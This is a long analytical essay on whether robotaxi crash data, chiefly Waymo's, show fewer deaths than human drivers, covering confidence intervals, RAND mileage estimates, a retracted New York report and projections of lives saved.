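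The newest vehicle in the service is the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Cybercabs crashed eight times in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Readers can't calculate a crash rate from that number without the Cybercabs' mileage.

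## Judging whether there are enough miles to compare deaths

Even a company that publishes its mileage may have driven too few miles for anyone to compare its death rate with human drivers'. In the four cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, 330,541 human-driven vehicles were in crashes with nonfatal injuries and 4,895 were in fatal crashes, a ratio of about 68 to one. As a fleet drives, evidence about injuries therefore accumulates far faster than evidence about deaths.

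The precision of a crash rate depends mainly on the number of crashes used to calculate it. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly twice the square root of the count. The margin is about 40 crashes, or 10%, for a count of 400, and about four crashes, or 100%, for a count of four.

The amount of human driving hardly matters when judging whether Waymo has driven enough miles to compare deaths. Streetsblog NYC (2026) quotes Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, who likened Waymo to a rookie who gets two hits in his first five at-bats and "claims to be a .400 hitter". That comparison is fair for deaths, since a hitter whose true average is .250 would get at least two hits in five at-bats 37% of the time. Schwartz added that Waymo's 200 million miles were a thousandth of a percent of what Americans had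 driven in the same years, but that percentage is irrelevant.

Waymo explains why with an example about exams. If 30% of a school district's pupils fail a test, a class of 20 should have about six failures. A class with only one failure has done significantly better than the district, but a class with ten hasn't done significantly worse. Both results are almost the same whether the district has 1,000 pupils or 100,000, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the class of 20.

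### The rule of three

A fleet with no deaths has a measured death rate of zero, but that doesn't mean it will never kill anyone. The rule of three gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

chance of no deaths = e^(−r × n)

where e is about 2.718. For 95% confidence, the upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, r × n must equal 3, which gives

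upper bound = 3 / n

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. The 95% upper bound on their fatal-crash rate is therefore 3 divided by 50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so the result doesn't rule out a rate for Waymo nearly three times as high. Average human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

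In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock used the rule in reverse. They asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives 275 million miles.

That is the easiest test, because it requires a perfect record and shows only that the cars are no worse. RAND's other two tests need much more driving:

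| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row gives the distance needed to measure the death rate to within 20%. That takes about 96 deaths, and at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many. The last row gives how far a fleet that really is 20% safer must drive to have an 80% chance of proving it.

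Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the public used them. At its current pace, Waymo's fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months.

Waymo passed 275 million driverless miles in July 2026 but did not meet RAND's test, because its cars had already been in two fatal crashes. RAND's distance is also based on deaths per mile for all traffic, which is the wrong unit for a single fleet. With the matching human rate of 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a fleet would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to pass.

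The rule of three doesn't work on a stretch of miles that someone picks afterwards for having no fatal crashes. For example, Waymo drove about 166 million miles between its second fatal crash, in September 2025, and its third, in August 2026, but an advocate who cites those miles has to count the crashes at either end.

### Two fatal crashes where human drivers would have had six

At the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, average drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles to June 2026 would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's cars were in two. The table shows how much two crashes can prove, and what other counts would have meant:

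| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% interval for the number expected | The same interval per 100 million miles | Excludes the human rate of 2.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 1.4 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.01 to 2.1 | Yes, barely |
| 2 (Waymo's count) | 0.2 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 2.7 | No |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 0.4 to 3.8 | No |

The upper limit for zero crashes is 3.7 instead of 3 because these intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top.

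Two fatal crashes are a third of the number expected from human drivers over the same distance, but drivers no safer than average would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The Dallas crash in August weakened the evidence by raising the count to three. Human drivers would be expected to have about 6.5 fatal crashes over the distance covered by then, and they would have three or fewer 11% of the time.

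The expected number is uncertain. The human data cover 2021 to 2024, but Waymo drove about four-fifths of its miles after that, some of them in Atlanta, which the data leave out. Deaths per mile have since fallen about 15% nationally. If the fatal crash rate in these cities fell by as much, the expected number of fatal crashes for human drivers would be five instead of six. Only a count of zero would then be low enough to rule out the human rate.

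Correcting for when and where Waymo drives could have the opposite effect. The smallest of Scanlon and colleagues' factors for place and time was 1.41. If it also applied to fatal crashes, the expected number would be 8.4, and two crashes would be few enough to rule out the human rate. It may not apply, because Waymo does much of its driving on slow streets, where crashes are less often deadly.

### How many miles would be enough

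The distance a fleet needs depends on how much safer it really is. These figures give the mileage at which a fleet would have about an 80% chance of excluding the human rate of 2.2:

| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 330 million |
| 50% | about 1.1 billion |
| 20% | about 8 billion |

Koopman told The New Republic that Waymo would "have to go a billion miles before we know how fatalities turn out". That is about right if Waymo's cars halve the rate of fatal crashes. If they cut it by 80%, far fewer miles could be enough to prove it, and if they cut it by only 20%, a billion miles would probably be too few.

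CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* calls for more miles. Michael Barnard wrote it in reply to Slotkin's drug-trial comparison. He cites the Gates Foundation, which paid for smaller schools after noticing that many of the best schools were small. Small schools have more variable results, so they are also common among the worst, and the expected gains did not appear. Waymo would need fewer miles than Barnard suggests to show a large reduction in deaths in the cities where it operates. His better argument is that the miles should include more climates and kinds of road, since we would learn little about driving in snow from a billion miles in Phoenix.

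Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to report deaths separately. The New Republic reports that the company has walked back a claim that its technology was "already reducing traffic injuries and fatalities". Waymo has published a human benchmark for fatal crashes and plans to compare its own record with it once its calculations show that a difference could be detectable. Fixing the method in advance is good practice, because a company that could choose when to publish might do so just after a lucky stretch.

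### From injuries to deaths

Piper, writing in The Argument, agrees that deaths are too rare to judge Waymo by, but she doesn't think anyone has to wait for more data on them. She says the standard practice when an outcome is very rare is to study a more common one. She thinks Waymo's results for injuries and airbag deployments give "more than enough grounds to place our bets" about deaths.

The bet relies on an assumption about how deadly the remaining crashes are:

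fatal crashes = injury crashes × share of injury crashes that kill someone

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes. If fatal crashes had not fallen too, each remaining injury crash would have to be about 5.6 times as likely to kill someone.

Crashes that set off an airbag fell by at least as much as injury crashes did. This is strong evidence that the software didn't mostly prevent gentle crashes and leave the violent ones, which could have reduced injury crashes without a matching fall in deaths.

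Another possibility is that many deaths happen in the kinds of crash that the software is worst at preventing. Waymo's results differ a lot by type of crash:

| Type of crash | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
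| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Software can stop a car from running a red light, but it can do much less about a driver who comes up from behind at 98 mph. In all three of Waymo's fatal crashes, another road user set off the collision, and two began when someone drove into the back of a vehicle. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of human drivers' fatal crashes were of a kind that a robotaxi can't avoid, and it prevented 95% of the rest, fatal crashes would fall by about two-thirds. That is less than the reduction in injuries, but still large.

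A rare failure that kills people without first causing many injuries is the hardest to rule out, because injury figures can't rule out a failure that hasn't happened yet. One example is a fault in an update that goes to every car at once. By the rule of three, a kind of fatal crash that has never happened in 271.3 million miles could still have a rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate for all fatal crashes.

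Fewer crashes do not always mean fewer deaths. NHTSA's long-term evaluation of antilock brakes, published in 2009, found that the brakes reduced crashes of all kinds by 6% in cars but made almost no difference to fatal ones. Fewer pedestrians died, but more cars ran off the road. However, an effect of 6% is much easier to cancel out than one of 82%.

Waymo's own fatal crashes provide a weak check. The table takes the 6.5 fatal crashes expected of human drivers by 7 August and shows how likely Waymo's count of three would be if its cars prevented different shares of them:

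| Fatal crashes prevented | Expected number for Waymo | Chance of exactly three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 7% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 22% |
| 82%, as for all injuries | 1.2 | 8% |
| 95%, as for serious injury or worse | 0.3 | 0.4% |

Three crashes fit an 82% reduction about as well as they fit no reduction, so they neither confirm nor contradict Piper's inference. They do make a 95% reduction in deaths unlikely.

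Piper is right to expect fewer deaths. For deaths not to fall, the remaining crashes would have to be several times deadlier, and the airbag data show no sign of that. We can only guess how many fewer deaths there would be. She is also right that governments often act on weaker evidence, but they should still make clear that the drop in deaths is a prediction.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Simulation makes it possible to test software on fatal crashes without waiting for new ones. In Waymo's simulated replays of the Chandler crashes, the software avoided 100% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

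The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because somebody who runs a red light at high speed is driving far worse than usual, and almost any sober, attentive driver in that person's place would avoid the crash. The 82% is more informative, because the software had to cope with somebody else's mistake. When Waymo published the study in 2021, it said that the software avoided or made milder every crash except those in which another vehicle hit its car from behind, which matches the pattern in Waymo's injury data.

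The simulations are weaker evidence than crashes on real roads. Waymo tested its own software, and the results depend on how accurately it reconstructed the crashes and how it assumed the other driver would react. The simulations also leave out any new crashes the software would cause, so 82% isn't an estimate of the reduction in deaths.

### Waymo and New York's for-hire drivers

A July 2026 report on New York City showed how much a claim about rare crashes can depend on a handful of events. Schwartz's research programme at Hunter College wrote it with Open Plans, a group that campaigns for less driving. The report compared Waymo's cars nationwide with the city's for-hire vehicles (taxis, Ubers and Lyfts). Open Plans' press release, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, argued that this was the right comparison because robotaxis would replace professional drivers, whom it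 called "14-times safer" than the city's average driver.

Waymo's cars had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the for-hire vehicles. But their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was one and a half times as high nationwide, and more than three times as high in the San Francisco Bay Area. City Journal, a policy magazine that supports admitting robotaxis to New York, published the counts behind these rates:

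| | Waymo, nationwide | New York for-hire vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 220 million, since 2020 | 1.75 billion, in 2025 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 2.15 |
| Fatal or serious-injury crashes | 3 | 16 |
| Rate per million miles | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| 95% interval for that rate | 0.003 to 0.040 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
| Fatal crashes alone | 2 | 15 |

The two intervals overlap almost completely. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the for-hire rate, calculated directly from the counts, is 1.5, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 5.2. Waymo's rate could therefore have been anywhere from 72% lower to about five times as high. One fewer Waymo crash would have made the ratio 1.0. The Bay Area figure was even less certain, because its published interval of 0.004 to 0.108 implies only two crashes.

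The paper acknowledges this, stating that the data "cannot rule out Waymo having a comparable KSI rate", where KSI means "killed or seriously injured". But it also states that Waymo had a "significantly higher rate" of such crashes, and the press reported the higher rate. Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that a co-author dismissed Waymo's safety claims as "thin" because its cars "just haven't driven enough". Too few miles would be an equally good reason to doubt that Waymo is more dangerous.

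A week later, Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, attacked the finding in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (2026). He began with the San Francisco crash of January 2025, when the Waymo was empty and standing still. That crash made up a third of the case against Waymo, which shows how little evidence there was. But this doesn't justify dropping the crash from Waymo's total. Some of the 16 for-hire crashes must also have been other people's fault, and a fair count that dropped the Waymo crash would have to drop those too.

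The report also used different definitions of serious injury for the groups it compared, which more miles would not have fixed. City Journal, crediting Jonathan Nolan, explained that the authors applied a broad formula, which included concussions and fractures, to police records for all the city's vehicles. For the for-hire fleet, they used the taxi regulator's count of "critical" injuries, which covers only those that are life-threatening or likely to cause long-term disability.

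The mismatch showed in the ratio of serious-or-fatal crashes to fatal ones. Citywide, it was 3,188 to 252, or about 13 to one. Among for-hire vehicles it was 16 to 15, which would mean that taxis almost never injured anyone seriously without killing someone. The same mismatch made professional drivers look 14 times safer than average. City Journal estimated that at the citywide ratio, the for-hire fleet would have had about 190 serious-or-fatal crashes, which would make Waymo's rate about eight times lower than the fleet's instead of one and a half times higher.

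The authors withdrew the safety analysis within days, according to Vital City, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) reports that in the revised version, Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Schwartz said that on a second look "maybe it's not as bad as we made it sound", and predicted that robotaxis would eventually be clearly safer than professional drivers. The report's web page, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, now calls Waymo's preliminary record "encouraging" and doesn't mention the retraction.

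If the revision kept Waymo's three crashes and 220 million miles, it must have raised the for-hire count from 16 to about 180, which is close to City Journal's estimate. The 95% interval for the 87% reduction would then run from about 60% to 97%. Three Waymo crashes are enough to show a difference if the for-hire fleet would have had about 23 over the same distance, but not if it would have had two.

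The correction doesn't settle the comparison of deaths, because that comparison never depended on the definition of a serious injury. Waymo had two fatal crashes, or 0.91 per 100 million miles, and the for-hire fleet had 15, or 0.86 per 100 million miles. Waymo's rate is about 1.1 times the fleet's, with an interval from 0.12 to 4.6. Either could therefore be several times safer than the other, so the figures don't establish that the two are "essentially tied", as City Journal called them.

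New York's own trial of Waymo covered too few miles to show whether its cars crash less often than human drivers. Vital City calls the trial a success because eight cars, each with a specialist at the wheel, had no reported collisions between August 2025 and March 2026. If each car averaged 100 miles a day for 200 days, they drove 160,000 miles in total. By the rule of three, their collision rate could still have been as high as 19 per million miles, more than four times the rate of police-reported crashes among the human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study.

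City Journal complains that the state demands a certainty that would take "many billions of miles" to reach, while preventing Waymo from driving those miles there. That distance is about right for deaths. A fleet would need about 2.9 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it had half the fatal crash rate of New York's for-hire drivers. The same test for injury crashes would take about 12 million miles.

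## Turning a crash rate into lives saved

The quickest way to estimate how many lives self-driving cars would save is to multiply a year's road deaths by a robotaxi fleet's percentage reduction in crashes. Using NHTSA's estimate of 36,640 deaths for 2025 and Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes gives about 30,000 lives a year. Using Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or worse gives nearly 35,000. The claim that autonomous vehicles "could save tens of thousands of lives each year" appears under the title of Slotkin's *Noema* essay. Bailey and Erickson quote a 2015 article in The Atlantic in which the same calculation for the whole world gave 50 million lives saved in half a century.

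The multiplication is correct only if four things are true:

- Deaths fall by as much as injuries do. Waymo has had too few fatal crashes to show this.
- A reduction measured on city streets also applies to rural roads and motorways. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways.
- Every company's cars are as safe as Waymo's. Cruise's were not.
- Automated cars do all the driving. According to The New Republic, 92% of American households have at least one car.

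### A low and a high estimate

A better estimate makes each of these a separate input:

lives saved per year = yearly deaths × share on comparable roads × share of driving there replaced × reduction in deaths per mile

The table uses 36,640 deaths and two sets of assumptions. The last column shows how the low estimate changes when only one input is set to its high value.

| Input | Low case | High case | Lives saved if only this input is high |
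|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths on comparable roads | 40% | 70% | about 260 |
| Share of driving there that robotaxis replace | 2% | 50% | about 3,700 |
| Reduction in deaths per mile | 50% | 80% | about 230 |
| **Lives saved per year** | **about 150** | **about 10,300** | |

The high estimate is 70 times the low one, mostly because it assumes self-driving cars replace a larger share of driving. Even if the cars in the low case never had a fatal crash, they would save only about 290 lives a year. Whether Waymo is 80% or 90% safer therefore affects the national total much less than how much human driving the cars replace.

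The road shares are rough assumptions. The low figure is meant to cover city streets like those where Waymo has a crash record, and the high one adds urban freeways and some rural roads. The 50% reduction allows for the possibility that deaths fall less than injuries do, or that other companies' cars are less safe than Waymo's.

Replacing 2% of the driving on comparable roads is more ambitious than it sounds. Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars drive a little over 200 million miles a year, or about 70,000 miles each, six times the average for an American vehicle. Even at that mileage, it would take about 380,000 robotaxis if the comparable roads carry 40% of the country's mileage as well as 40% of its deaths. The New Republic cites a forecast by S&P Global Mobility that autonomous vehicles will make up 0.5% of the American light-vehicle market in 2035, or around 85,000 vehicles. Building the fleet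 would take four and a half years of sales at that rate.

The forecast may be too low, because Waymo's total driverless mileage more than doubled between September 2025 and June 2026. If its yearly mileage doubled every year, Waymo would reach the low case in about seven years. Reaching the high case would take more than twelve years, and few companies sustain that growth rate for so long.

At its present size, Waymo probably saves a few lives a year. People driving 200 million miles in the same cities would have four to five fatal crashes. Preventing 50% to 80% of those would save two to four lives.

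The formula underestimates the effect of a small fleet, because a two-car crash doesn't happen if either car avoids it. With about 1.5 vehicles in the average fatal crash, the low case could be as high as 220 lives saved. Either number is small compared with the usual yearly change in road deaths. Deaths fell by about 2,600 between 2024 and 2025, when robotaxis accounted for a negligible share of the country's driving.

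### How much extra driving would cancel the benefit

The formula also assumes that people travel as much as before. Suppose automated miles carry a fraction r less risk than human ones. Replacing M human miles with automated ones and adding A more automated miles changes the expected deaths from M to (1 − r) × (M + A), in units of the human death rate. Deaths rise only if

A / M > r / (1 − r)

| Reduction in risk per mile (r) | Added miles that cancel the benefit, for each mile replaced |
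|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 95% | 19 |

Zipper gives the example of cars that are 20% safer but increase total driving by 30%, which would raise crashes by 4%. His arithmetic is right if the cars do all the driving (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), but the result depends on the modest 20%. If the cars were 80% safer, crashes would fall by 74% even with the same extra driving.

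Waymo says that for its service to cause a net increase in crashes, it "would need to increase overall VMT by over 80%" (VMT is vehicle miles traveled). This seems to treat the percentage reduction in crash risk as the percentage growth in mileage needed to cancel it out. Suppose robotaxis have 80% lower crash risk per mile than human drivers and drive all the added miles. If they replaced all human driving, total mileage would have to grow by 400% before crashes rose. If they replaced only 1% of it, growth of just 4% would be enough. Waymo's 80% is right if they replace a fifth of it. It would also be right if robotaxis took over all of today's driving and people drove the extra miles themselves, which is hard to imagine.

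Waymo's conclusion is probably still correct for its own cars. For it to be wrong at any level of adoption, the cars would have to add more than four miles of driving for every mile they replaced, and no published forecast comes near that.

Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, produced the most cited forecast of how self-driving cars will affect vehicle miles, a meta-analysis of about 25 studies. *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (Lopez, 2026) reports that they forecast an average increase of 5.95%, with 5.3% for shared automated cars and 6.9% for cars that people don't share. The increase for shared cars conflicts with Waymo's statement that many studies show shared cars can greatly reduce mileage.

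If total mileage grew by 5.95% once all driving was automated, an 80% reduction in deaths per mile would reduce total deaths by 79%. Cars that were only 5% safer per mile would save no lives. The same growth would matter more if robotaxis had replaced only a tenth of human driving. They would add about 0.6 miles for each mile they replaced, so they would have to be at least 37% safer per mile to avoid increasing the number of deaths.

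Some forecasts of added mileage are much higher. In a review described by Mobility Lab, researchers in Vienna expected privately owned automated cars to increase mileage by 15% to 59%. If all driving were automated and the risk of death per mile fell by 80%, deaths would still fall by 68% even with a 59% increase in mileage.

Riggs objects in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?* that this literature consists mostly of simulations, modelled demand and old travel surveys. The criticism is fair, but it means the real increase could be larger as well as smaller than the models predict.

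Futurism cites an analysis by The Driverless Digest that found nearly half of Waymo's miles in San Francisco in 2025 were driven empty. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for each mile with a passenger, an 80% lower risk per vehicle mile becomes a 60% lower risk per trip than in a private car. Waymo compares better with Uber, because Uber drivers also travel between fares. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026) reports a warning from Naz and Mattingly that empty cars could as much as double the miles a city's population drives in a day. At that level, automated cars would have to be at least 50% safer per mile to keep the total risk from rising.

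Extra trips also benefit the people who take them. Bailey and Erickson mention disabled people who could get to jobs and medical appointments. A rise in deaths from added travel would be a real harm, but it would come with benefits that a rise from worse driving would not.

### Riders who leave trains and buses

A robotaxi can be safer than a private car and still increase deaths if its passengers would otherwise have taken the train. Zipper calls public transport "exceptionally safe" but gives no rate. Streetsblog estimates that it is 95% safer than driving. If that figure is per passenger mile, travel that would lead to 100 deaths by car would lead to five by public transport and 20 by a robotaxi with 80% lower risk than a car.

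On those numbers, a passenger who switches from a car to a robotaxi reduces risk by 80 units, and one who switches from a train increases it by 15. Robotaxis would save no lives overall if 84% of their passenger miles came from public transport. If they drove one empty mile for each occupied mile, that threshold would drop to 63%. For a robotaxi only 20% safer than a car, the threshold is 21% even without empty miles.

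Most American cities have too few transit riders for a large national fleet to get 63% of its passengers from trains and buses. That share is more plausible for a small fleet in central San Francisco or New York, where many people don't drive. Lost fares could also force transit agencies to cut services, and some remaining riders would then go back to driving. In a footnote in The Argument, Piper calls the point about trains "perfectly valid", but she thinks it belongs in a separate debate from Waymo's safety record. She adds that robotaxis could increase transit use by taking people to and from stations.

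### RAND's case for not waiting

The most influential projection of lives saved is RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They asked whether regulators should allow automated cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver, or wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths each year with and without automated cars. The user chooses how fast travel would grow without automated cars and how much safer ordinary cars would become. For automated cars, the user chooses when they arrive, how widely they spread, how they affect the demand for travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can be upgraded. The model does not predict any of these inputs.

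Kalra and Groves ran 500 combinations. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them:

| | Early introduction | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Year cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first, compared with human drivers | 10% better | nearly perfect |
| Safety later | about 90% better by 2035 | |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
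| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saved more lives under nearly every combination in the short run and under every combination in the long run, when the difference was sometimes more than half a million lives.

This result follows largely from the assumptions. In the example, the early cars are about 90% safer by 2035, five years before the other cars go on sale. From then on, waiting has no safety advantage to make up for the lost time. Before 2035, the early cars are safer than human drivers, so they can increase deaths only by adding travel. At the start, that would take more than 0.11 added miles for each mile replaced.

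The important assumption is that the cars improve by being on the road. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could do about as well if the cars improved quickly without wide deployment, but they thought this implausible. Waymo's history suggests that such improvement was possible. The company had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after only 7.1 million driverless miles, less than it now drives in two weeks. It would have passed RAND's stricter 75% test on injuries with a tiny fleet.

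The RAND study is less relevant to Waymo than its supporters think. Waymo cites it to explain why cities shouldn't wait for perfect cars, but the difficult question in the study was whether to accept cars that are barely safer than human drivers. If Waymo's results for injuries carry over to deaths, delaying its expansion will lead to more deaths whether or not more driving would improve its software. The study is more relevant to a newer company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. It doesn't support allowing cars that are more dangerous than people, although RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had suggested that allowing them might eventually save lives if the cars improved faster as a result.

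The estimate of 1.1 million lives saved by 2070 is also based on a timeline that didn't happen. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and the country has fewer than 4,000 robotaxis in 2026.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the work, which was peer reviewed. Readers can check the reasoning because the inputs that determine the result are stated openly.

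### What a year's delay would cost

Advocates often use the projection to blame delay for deaths. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, asked in 2016, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" Slotkin writes that the double standard for machines "allows people to die" by slowing their adoption.

In the staged estimate, starting the whole rollout a year late delays each level of savings by a year. The total loss is therefore one year of savings at the level the rollout finally reaches, or roughly 10,300 lives in the high case and 150 in the low one. A city council that refuses a permit delays much less than the whole rollout. If Waymo has a limited number of cars, it may send them to another city, where they would save lives instead.

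RAND's authors were more cautious than many who cite them. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the report's similar conclusion that "a middle ground" might save the most lives.

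Cruise is a partial test of that warning. After one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise faced a public outcry and reached a settlement of roughly $10 million. California regulators also fined the company, finding that it had not been fully truthful. General Motors closed it in December 2024. The backlash ended Cruise but not the industry, since Waymo kept growing.

Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a lower total is not enough, because it matters who dies. He imagines a world where automated cars cut yearly deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crossing, hit by a car that ran a red light. In another example, robotaxi passengers never die but three times as many pedestrians do. Tripling the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022 would give about 22,600, still far below today's total for all road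 users.

These examples, which Koopman calls hypothetical, show that "fewer deaths" can't be the only test, but they don't describe Waymo. Its cars have had 93% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers, so people outside its cars seem to benefit at least as much as those inside. Koopman would require automated cars to meet several minimum standards, including no added risk for any group of road users and no increase in harm per person from extra travel. Once they meet those standards, he sees no reason to wait for them to be perfect.

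Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) rejects the goal of fewer deaths and argues that cities should aim for zero, for instance with bike lanes that cars physically can't enter. It responds to Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, who said that society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot and that the company plans for "when", not "whether", its cars are in fatal crashes. Streetsblog makes a good case for building the lanes but a weak one against robotaxis, because a city that aims for zero deaths still has to choose what to allow on its streets until it gets there.

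### Speed limiters, smaller vehicles and street design

Zipper's stronger argument is that other measures could save more lives for less money. He lists devices that stop drivers from exceeding the speed limit, restrictions on oversized SUVs and pickups, narrower lanes, roundabouts, protected bike lanes and traffic cameras. He says these have reliably reduced crashes and many would "cost a pittance", but he gives no effect size for any of them.

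There is good evidence that street design saves lives, though some of the reported reductions are implausibly large. Roundabouts slow traffic down and replace right-angle collisions with glancing ones, which makes a large drop in fatal crashes believable, but not a complete one. Bailey and Erickson cite a 2004 study by Maryland's highway agency, which found that fatal crash rates fell by 100% where the state had installed roundabouts. Fatal crashes at any one junction are so rare that a few years without one prove little. Highway agencies also tend to rebuild junctions after a bad run of crashes, when the numbers would often have fallen anyway.

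An analysis of 53 countries from 1994 to 2015 found that those that had adopted the Safe System approach had the lowest death rates per person and the fastest declines. Minnesota, one of the first American states to adopt it, cut its road deaths by 40% in ten years. A 40% fall nationwide from the 2025 level would save about 14,700 lives a year, more than the high case for robotaxis. But road deaths were falling nationally for much of Minnesota's ten-year period, so we can't attribute the whole 40% to its new policy.

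Zipper's best example is Helsinki and Oslo, which have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist death and have no robotaxis. Local leaders credited slower speed limits, wider pavements, higher car fees and stricter enforcement. By the rule of three, a year with no deaths is compatible with an average of up to three a year, so luck may have helped, though even three would be very low for a city of that size.

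We can estimate the lives that speed limiters in cars would save in the same way as for robotaxis. NHTSA's head says about a third of road deaths involve speeding. We'll assume that the government requires limiters in all new cars and that they would prevent half of those deaths once every car had one. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA quoted in The New Republic, thinks new safety features would take about 25 years to reach every car. If cars were replaced at a steady pace, 40% would have limiters after ten years, saving about 2,400 lives a year. That is about 16 times as many as in the low case for robotaxis, which is roughly what S&P's forecast implies for the late 2030s.

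Waymo makes the opposite comparison, pointing out that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only a quarter of all crashes, while its own cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes of every type. Waymo is right about the effect per car, but if every car had automatic braking, it would prevent half of that quarter, or about 12% of all crashes. Robotaxis would have to replace about 15% of all driving to prevent as many.

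The critics are probably right, then, about which measures could save more lives over the next decade. But their proposals also have to be adopted. Speed limiters won't save lives if Congress never requires them, just as robotaxis won't help people who keep driving themselves. The New Republic says that NHTSA finds it exceedingly difficult to mandate even automatic braking and alcohol interlocks, and that the country still has no national seat-belt law, although belts cut deaths among people in passenger cars by 45%.

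### Whether cities have to choose

Piper replies to Zipper that cost-effectiveness is a test for government spending, and "taxpayers have to pay zero dollars for Waymo". A city only has to not ban it. She also supports protected bike lanes, speed cameras and better crossings, and sees none of them as a reason to keep robotaxis out. Waymo makes the same argument, and adds that safer streets would make its rides safer. The New Republic, despite its doubts, agrees that robotaxis can coexist with public transport and better street design.

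This is a convincing reply to the claim that robotaxis are a poor use of public money. Robotaxis can still harm the public by adding traffic, taking up kerb space and drawing fares away from transit. Those harms are a reason to regulate and charge for robotaxis, which a city can do without banning them. Streetsblog USA mentions congestion pricing and tolls that vary with traffic. A charge on miles driven without passengers would deal more directly with the driving that benefits nobody.

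Zipper accepts that cities can do several things at once, but he worries that officials will use the promise of self-driving cars as "a new excuse to dither" over unpopular changes to streets. He also worries that exaggerated safety claims will help the industry persuade Congress to stop states and cities from managing the technology. The first concern is still a prediction, since he doesn't name a city that has cancelled a street project for this reason. The second is more concrete, because the SELF DRIVE Act would override state rules. If Congress took away cities' power to charge for empty miles or limit the number of cars, permitting robotaxis would cost the public more than Piper says.

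RAND's *The Road to Zero* describes a United States in 2050 with widespread automation and roads designed to slow traffic where crashes are most dangerous. The lives saved by each can't be added together, because slower traffic and automated driving would often prevent the same crash. If street design and other measures first cut deaths by 30%, robotaxis would save about 7,200 lives a year in the high case, down from about 10,300.
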